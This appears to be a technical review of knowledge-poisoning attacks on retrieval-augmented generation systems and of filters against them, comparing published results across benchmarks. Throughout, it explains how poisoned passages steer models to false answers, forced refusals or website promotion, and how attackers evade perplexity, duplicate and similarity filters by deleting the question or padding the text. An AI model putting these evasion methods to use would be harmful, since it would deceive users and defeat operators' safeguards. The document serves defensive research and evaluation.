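In training Confundo, Hu and colleagues similarly reward passages that still work when the user words the question differently. They report that slight rewording can halve the effectiveness of earlier attacks, a much bigger effect than most in the table. That figure probably applies to the most fragile attacks they compared, because rewording weakens passages optimized heavily for one wording more than it weakens PoisonedRAG's ordinary prose.

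In *POISONCRAFT* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker doesn't know what users will ask, and so optimizes passages for a separate collection of sample questions on many topics. The passages are meant to make the system recommend a particular website while still answering correctly. Paraphrasing a user's question has little to disrupt, because no passage depends on that question's wording. However, the attacker needs the retriever's parameters and poisons 0.5% of the knowledge base, which is 5,000 passages in a collection of a million.

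An operator could also reword the retrieved passages. Unlike rewording the question, this changes the attacker's text, so it should break up token sequences optimized to influence the model. However, a faithful rewrite would preserve a fluent false claim.

Wang and colleagues tested a comparable defense, SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the language model's input. With Contriever as the retriever, it lowered Joint-GCG's success rate on MS-MARCO from 94% to 53% with Llama 3 and from 96% to 56% with Qwen2. Without the defense, unoptimized passages succeeded 51% and 49% of the time, so SmoothLLM removed most of the benefit of optimization but left the plain false text about as effective as before. It also lowered accuracy in the absence of an attack by five percentage points for both models.

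Rewriting passages with a language model would take more computation, because the system would have to rewrite all k passages before answering. Each rewrite could also corrupt a name or figure in a clean passage.

### Duplicate-text filtering

Duplicate removal by hashing has nothing to remove when an attacker adds only one passage per question, as in CorruptRAG, Joint-GCG and the soft-failure attack. These attacks use a single passage because it takes less effort to insert and is less likely to attract attention, not because it defeats hashing.

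POISONCRAFT adds thousands of passages, but they also escape exact matching. They share the same opening, which promotes the website, and the same list of common words, but each ends with its own optimized string, which changes its hash. A near-duplicate filter might do much better, because the passages share so much text. CorruptRAG also reuses its template across questions, but blocking the template's typical vocabulary would not stop the attack for long. When the researchers deleted individual key words from the template, the success rate stayed at 90% or higher on all three question sets.

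### Knowledge expansion

Expanding retrieval from k = 5 to k = 30 left CorruptRAG's success rate about the same, even though clean passages then outnumbered its single poisoned passage 29 to 1. In principle, expansion should be strongest against an attack that uses only one poisoned passage. The soft-failure attack did slightly better with more passages. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, its success rate rose from 86% at k = 4 to 92% at k = 10.

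The extra passages may have failed to help because few of them contained the correct answer. The CorruptRAG researchers therefore tested a stronger defense, which they call correct knowledge expansion. They had GPT-4o-mini write five passages supporting the correct answer to each target question, added these to the knowledge base, and raised k to 10. The table shows the attack success rates without and with this defense.

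| Attack, one poisoned passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG (template) | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
| CorruptRAG (rewritten) | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

The researchers write that the defense reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 1%, but it did so only on HotpotQA. The drop is still large on the other two datasets, which suggests that ordinary expansion works poorly against PoisonedRAG because of a lack of correct passages. The figures without the defense appear to come from the main tests with k = 5, so retrieving more passages could explain part of the drop.

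CorruptRAG lost only 14 to 24 points, probably because its passage gives the model a reason to disregard the majority. It describes the correct answer as one that outdated sources still give, so five passages with that answer seem to confirm the claim. A PoisonedRAG passage states a different answer without explaining why other passages disagree.

Correct knowledge expansion is useful as an experiment but hardly practical as a defense. The operator would have to know which questions the attacker had chosen and their correct answers, and could then answer them without retrieval. More realistically, the operator could add reliable sources on important topics, though these might not cover the questions under attack.

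### What attackers gain by adapting, and who chooses the settings

Adaptive tests show what an attacker has to give up or add to pass a defense, which tests with a fixed attack can't show. Joint-GCG lost a good part of its success rate when it had to pass the perplexity filter, so the filter had some value against that attack. Chang and colleagues' attacker needed a second copy of the text. Their attack costs as little as $0.21 per question in fees for a commercial embedding model, so having to optimize against several rewordings instead of one is unlikely to deter anyone.

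Adaptive attackers still need information about the target system, and some tests give them a lot of it. Joint-GCG normally uses the real retrieval results for the target question. When Wang and colleagues replaced these with passages invented by GPT-4o-mini, the success rate on MS-MARCO with Contriever and Qwen2 fell from 96% to 58%, even with no perplexity limit. Unoptimized attack passages scored only nine points lower. Chang and colleagues' tokens also transfer unevenly between embedding models. Tokens optimized on a small Qwen3 model got the document retrieved only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model.

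In all these tests, the people who built the attack also chose the settings of the defense. Wang and colleagues allowed any perplexity within the normal range of MS-MARCO text. A stricter limit would have left the attacker less room but produced more false positives. The soft-failure tests stopped at k = 10, although Zou and colleagues had gone up to 50. Chang and colleagues assumed that the operator removes only passages with high perplexity, so they counted an average of 14.4 as a success for the attacker even though it is less than a third of the clean average. The attackers also adapted to a fixed defense, and no operator could respond by adding a check for repeated text.

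## Benchmarks, stronger versions of the defenses and re-measurements

RAG Security Bench (RSB), the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, runs 13 attacks against seven defenses in a single set-up. Some of the team also built CorruptRAG, and the benchmark includes both their own attacks and those of other groups. By default, it uses Contriever as the retriever, GPT-4o-mini to write the answers and k = 5. The seven defenses include perplexity filtering and paraphrasing but not duplicate-text filtering. Knowledge expansion appears only in side experiments.

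### The baselines in RSB

The table gives RSB's results for the black-box PoisonedRAG attack. TrustRAG is a newer defense that removes groups of similar passages.

| Question set | ASR, no defense | ASR, paraphrasing | ASR, perplexity filter | ASR, TrustRAG | Accuracy, no attack or defense | Accuracy, attack with TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 62% | 62% | 60% | 5% | 82% | 68% |
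| HotpotQA | 81% | 79% | 83% | 6% | 92% | 60% |
| MS-MARCO | 81% | 73% | 81% | 7% | 92% | 77% |

The attack did worse than in the original tests, largely because GPT-4o-mini wrote the answer texts. When GPT-4.1 wrote them, the success rate on Natural Questions rose from 62% to 84%.

In Zhang and colleagues' test on Natural Questions, the perplexity filter missed every PoisonedRAG passage and removed no clean ones. They scored passages with Llama 2 but do not give their threshold, which was evidently too high. The result agrees with the overlap in perplexity between clean and poisoned passages that Zou and colleagues found, but it doesn't show how a stricter threshold would have performed.

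Paraphrasing worked much better against AgentPoison, in which any question containing an optimized trigger string retrieves passages that make the system refuse to answer. Paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 99% to 48% on Natural Questions and from 100% to 25% on HotpotQA, presumably because rewording breaks up the trigger.

RSB also gives a rare indication of how much paraphrasing reduces accuracy. Phantom, another trigger attack, failed completely on Natural Questions because the retriever never returned its passages, and the system answered 99% of the questions correctly. With paraphrasing, accuracy fell to 69% and the system refused 30% of the questions. The paraphrasing model probably garbled questions that contained an odd trigger, so accuracy may fall less on ordinary questions.

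Changing k made little difference to most attacks on Natural Questions, where the top five passages usually include only one that supports the correct answer. Adding correct passages worked far better. Adding five per target question cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 11%, and adding 30 cut it to 3%. The rewritten version of CorruptRAG remained more effective, with its success rate falling from 88% to 50% and then 20%. But as with correct knowledge expansion, an operator would need to know the attacker's questions in advance.

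### Scoring the two halves of a passage

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGuard, which combines knowledge expansion with a finer perplexity filter. The system retrieves 15 passages instead of five, splits each in two and computes each half's log perplexity. It removes a passage if the difference between the halves is unusually large in either direction, if either half scores unusually high, or if the whole passage is unusually similar to the question. The language model then receives the five highest-ranked passages that remain.

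A passage counts as "unusual" if its value falls in the most extreme 2.5% of values from a random sample of 1,000 passages in the knowledge base. For the difference between halves, the 2.5% applies separately at each end. This rule can't work as written for similarity. In Natural Questions, 2.5% of the knowledge base is about 67,000 passages, and the 15 retrieved passages are the most similar ones, so the filter would remove nearly all of them. That didn't happen in the experiments, so the code must set the similarity threshold differently.

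The table compares Cheng and colleagues' results for RAGuard against PoisonedRAG with those for an ordinary perplexity filter and one that scores short windows of text. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Filter | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole passage | 40.7% / 69.7% | 58.7% / 70.4% | 41.6% / 39.6% |
| Perplexity, windows | 29.2% / 20.4% | 27.4% / 19.3% | 28.5% / 19.7% |
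| RAGuard | 3.8% / 2.8% | 5.9% / 9.9% | 7.6% / 3.9% |

Scoring windows of text helped but still removed about a fifth of the clean passages. RAGuard's parts were also much weaker separately than together. On MS-MARCO, the comparison of halves alone missed 35% of poisoned passages, and the similarity test alone missed 80%.

Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures are harder to trust. They report that 99.9% of answers on Natural Questions were correct under attack with RAGuard, but Zou and colleagues' system answered only 70% of the same questions correctly without an attack. They also report that exact duplicate filtering raised accuracy from 0% to 13.2%, but in the original tests the filter found no duplicates to remove. A different answering model might explain part of the first discrepancy but not the second.

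FilterRAG, from *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, 2025), scores each retrieved passage by how densely it uses words related to the question and its answer, and removes passages above a threshold. A small language model first answers the question from each passage separately. The filter then counts how often words close in meaning to those in the question or that answer occur in the passage, and divides by the number of different words in it. PoisonedRAG passages tend to score high because they are short and do little except restate the question and assert an answer.

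Because that threshold is hard to choose, a second version, ML-FilterRAG, trains a classifier on passages labeled as clean or poisoned. Perplexity is one of its four inputs, along with the word density, the word count before division and the probability of the small model's answer. Edemacu and colleagues report accuracy close to that of the original RAG system. But the classifier needs examples of the attack, and an attacker could lower the density by adding unrelated words, which increase the divisor.

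### From identical passages to similar ones

Although no two PoisonedRAG passages are identical, the five for a question all make the same claim about the same subject. In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.976 among poisoned passages on MS-MARCO and 0.309 among clean ones. TrustRAG and their own defense, RAGDefender, both use this difference.

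RAGDefender first estimates how many retrieved passages are poisoned. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the passages into two clusters and finds the five most distinctive terms in the retrieved set. The estimate is the size of the larger cluster if more than half of the passages contain most of those terms, and the size of the smaller cluster otherwise. For questions that need several passages, it counts the passages that are unusually similar to the rest. In both cases, it then finds the most similar pairs of passages, ranks passages by how often they appear in those pairs and how similar those pairs are, and removes the estimated number from the top of the ranking.

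Kim and colleagues report that, with RAGDefender in place, attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 3% of the time and accuracy was 73%, using GPT-4o and 20 poisoned passages against five clean ones. On MS-MARCO, an attacker who made the poisoned passages less alike succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without the defense. However, when the researchers added RAGDefender to a different RAG design, BlendedRAG, and used 30 poisoned passages, the attack still succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions and 78% on MS-MARCO.

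The clustering method never leaves either cluster empty, so the estimated number of poisoned passages is never zero, and RAGDefender removes at least one passage per question even when nobody has attacked the system. Kim and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by at most two percentage points, probably because the passage with the answer was usually kept.

TrustRAG groups the retrieved passages with k-means clustering and removes those that are too similar. The language model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. TrustRAG stopped PoisonedRAG better than any other defense in RSB, but it also discarded a lot of clean text. RSB's false-positive rate of 3% for TrustRAG under PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions understates this loss, because only about 4% of the retrieved passages were clean.

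The Phantom tests, in which the retriever returned only clean passages, are a better guide to how many clean passages TrustRAG removes. It removed 26% on Natural Questions, 31% on HotpotQA and 50% on MS-MARCO. Cheng and colleagues tested TrustRAG with no attack and measured similar rates of 21%, 33% and 47%.

Correct passages can also resemble each other, especially when several sources confirm the same fact. After Zhang and colleagues added five correct passages per question to Natural Questions, TrustRAG removed 94% of the clean passages retrieved during the PoisonedRAG attack. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set, they added 30 per question, and TrustRAG cut accuracy from 100% to 49% in the Phantom test, where no poisoned passage was retrieved. The added passages are unusually alike, since one model wrote them and each opens with the same question. Even so, a defense that removes similar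 passages can discard corroborating sources added to the knowledge base.

When an attacker adds only one passage, there is no group for either defense to find. RSB doesn't test this case because it ran CorruptRAG with several passages per question.

### The question as a giveaway

In PoisonedRAG's black-box attack, every poisoned passage opens with the target question, which clean passages rarely contain word for word. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, tested how much existing defenses depend on that opening question. For Natural Questions, they used PoisonedRAG's released passages, first intact and then with only the question deleted. They also generated new poisoned passages from templates for medical, financial and legal collections. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false-positive rate.

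| Defense | Natural Questions | Natural Questions, question deleted | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter (GPT-2) | 100% / 0.5% | 100% / 0.5% | 6.2% / 0% |
| Exact and near-duplicate filter | 67.8% / 0.5% | 98.9% / 0.9% | 49.6% / 0% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% / 6.5% | 76.3% / 6.1% | 0% / 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% / 2.5% | 17.2% / 11.7% | 0% / 5.5% |
| TrustRAG, filtering stage | 0% / 14.9% | 7.0% / 15.3% | 0% / 1.4% |
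| Check for the question's text | 0% / 2.5% | 88.2% / 2.3% | 0% / 0.5% |

The near-duplicate filter caught about a third of the poisoned passages on Natural Questions, more than exact hashing did, but almost none once the question was removed from the front of the passages. The shared question had evidently made them similar enough to flag. RAGuard also lost most of its effectiveness. Its similarity test depends on passages being close to the question, and having the question at the front probably made the two halves differ more.

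The last row shows a reference detector that does little more than check whether the passage contains the question. It did better than RAGuard on the original Natural Questions passages, so a defense can do well on such passages without being able to recognize false claims. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defenses and confirmed that eight used poisoned passages containing the question, while another five used passages with some other giveaway, such as unusual length or repeated text. In one of these five, word count alone separated poisoned from clean passages with an AUROC of 0.999.

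Deleting the question also reduces the number of poisoned passages retrieved. Contriever's top five included an average of 4.79 poisoned passages with the question and 2.40 without it. This matches Zou and colleagues' results for answer texts alone, which still succeeded on most questions. An attacker can therefore accept a lower success rate to get past filters that rely on the question.

TrustRAG and RAGDefender lost less because the five answer texts still resembled each other. Kumar and Sahaym confirmed this with the two systems' released code. Given five poisoned passages and five clean ones, TrustRAG removed 99.6% of the poisoned passages when they included the question and 98.0% when they didn't, while RAGDefender removed 88.4% and 83.0%. But when TrustRAG received only Contriever's top five passages, with the question included in the poisoned ones, it removed every passage for 84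 of 100 questions. The language model would then have had to answer from memory.

### Ranking well and deciding well

On Natural Questions, the GPT-2 perplexity filter missed every poisoned passage despite an AUROC of 0.773, well above chance. Kumar and Sahaym had set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean passages. With a looser threshold that removed 5% of the clean passages, the filter still missed 80.9% of the poisoned ones. If clean passages had scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and every poisoned passage scored 77, a poisoned passage would outscore a clean one 77% of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.77. But a filter that removed only scores above 99 would catch no poisoned passages, and one that caught them all would have to remove 23% of the clean ones.

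On the medical collection, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.993 and missed only 6.2% of the poisoned texts. The difference came largely from the wording, since GPT-4 wrote the poisoned texts for Natural Questions, while Kumar and Sahaym filled in templates for the medical collection. The poisoned financial texts also came from templates, but the filter missed all of them.

A threshold can also fail when the ranking stays good. If an attacker changes all the poisoned passages so that their scores drop from 0.9 to 0.4, they may still outrank nearly every clean passage, but a threshold of 0.5 no longer catches any. Something similar happened to a classifier that had learned to treat short passages as likely to be poisoned. Kumar and Sahaym, who trained it, padded the poisoned medical passages to normal length with shuffled words. The AUROC was still 0.953, but the miss rate at the chosen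 threshold rose from 0% to 98.6%. A threshold that removed 5% of clean passages would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%. An operator can set such a threshold from clean passages alone, but no threshold helps once an attack has made the rankings no better than chance.

Padding a poisoned passage with fluent prose lowers its perplexity by dilution, but padding it with shuffled words raises it, because each shuffled word is hard to predict from the words before it. Suppose a poisoned passage has 40 tokens with an average negative log-probability of 4.5, which gives a perplexity of 90. Adding 160 tokens of shuffled words with an average of 8 raises the overall average to 7.3 and the perplexity to about 1,480.

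On the medical collection, padding the poisoned passages with clean prose raised the perplexity filter's miss rate from 6.2% to 36.1% and RAGuard's from 0% to 51.9%. Both filters caught every passage padded with shuffled words. TrustRAG's filtering stage missed 78.1% with clean prose and 82.7% with shuffled words, probably because the added text made the poisoned passages less similar to each other. The retriever still returned 84% of the passages padded with clean prose, so the attack would be practical.

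### From small tests to real pipelines

Kumar and Sahaym evaluated each condition on only 40 questions. RAGuard's jump from 19.1% to 76.3% is unlikely to be chance, but smaller differences are less certain. They set the perplexity threshold at the 99th percentile of at most 200 clean passages, which was roughly the second-highest score in that sample. They also re-implemented most of the defenses, including RAGuard, and their versions may differ from the original code. For three of the four collections, they generated the poison from their own templates, which may make it easier to detect than an attacker's best text.

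The collections held 21,000 to 34,000 passages, compared with millions in the usual tests. With fewer clean passages to choose from, the retriever still returned 93% of the poisoned Natural Questions passages after the question was deleted from them. Many more would drop out of the results in the full knowledge base, so the experiment understates how much deleting the question would weaken the attack.

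Real systems also split documents into passages and often re-rank the results, whereas these tests mostly insert finished passages directly. Hu and colleagues' results with Confundo suggest that a split between the question and the false answer would weaken the attack, but it would also remove the cue that RAGuard and the near-duplicate filter relied on. If the poisoned text stays whole inside a longer passage, the surrounding prose lowers the passage's perplexity. Kumar and Sahaym used no re-ranker, which could move poisoned passages up or down. An operator would therefore have to measure both the attack and the filter after splitting and re-ranking.
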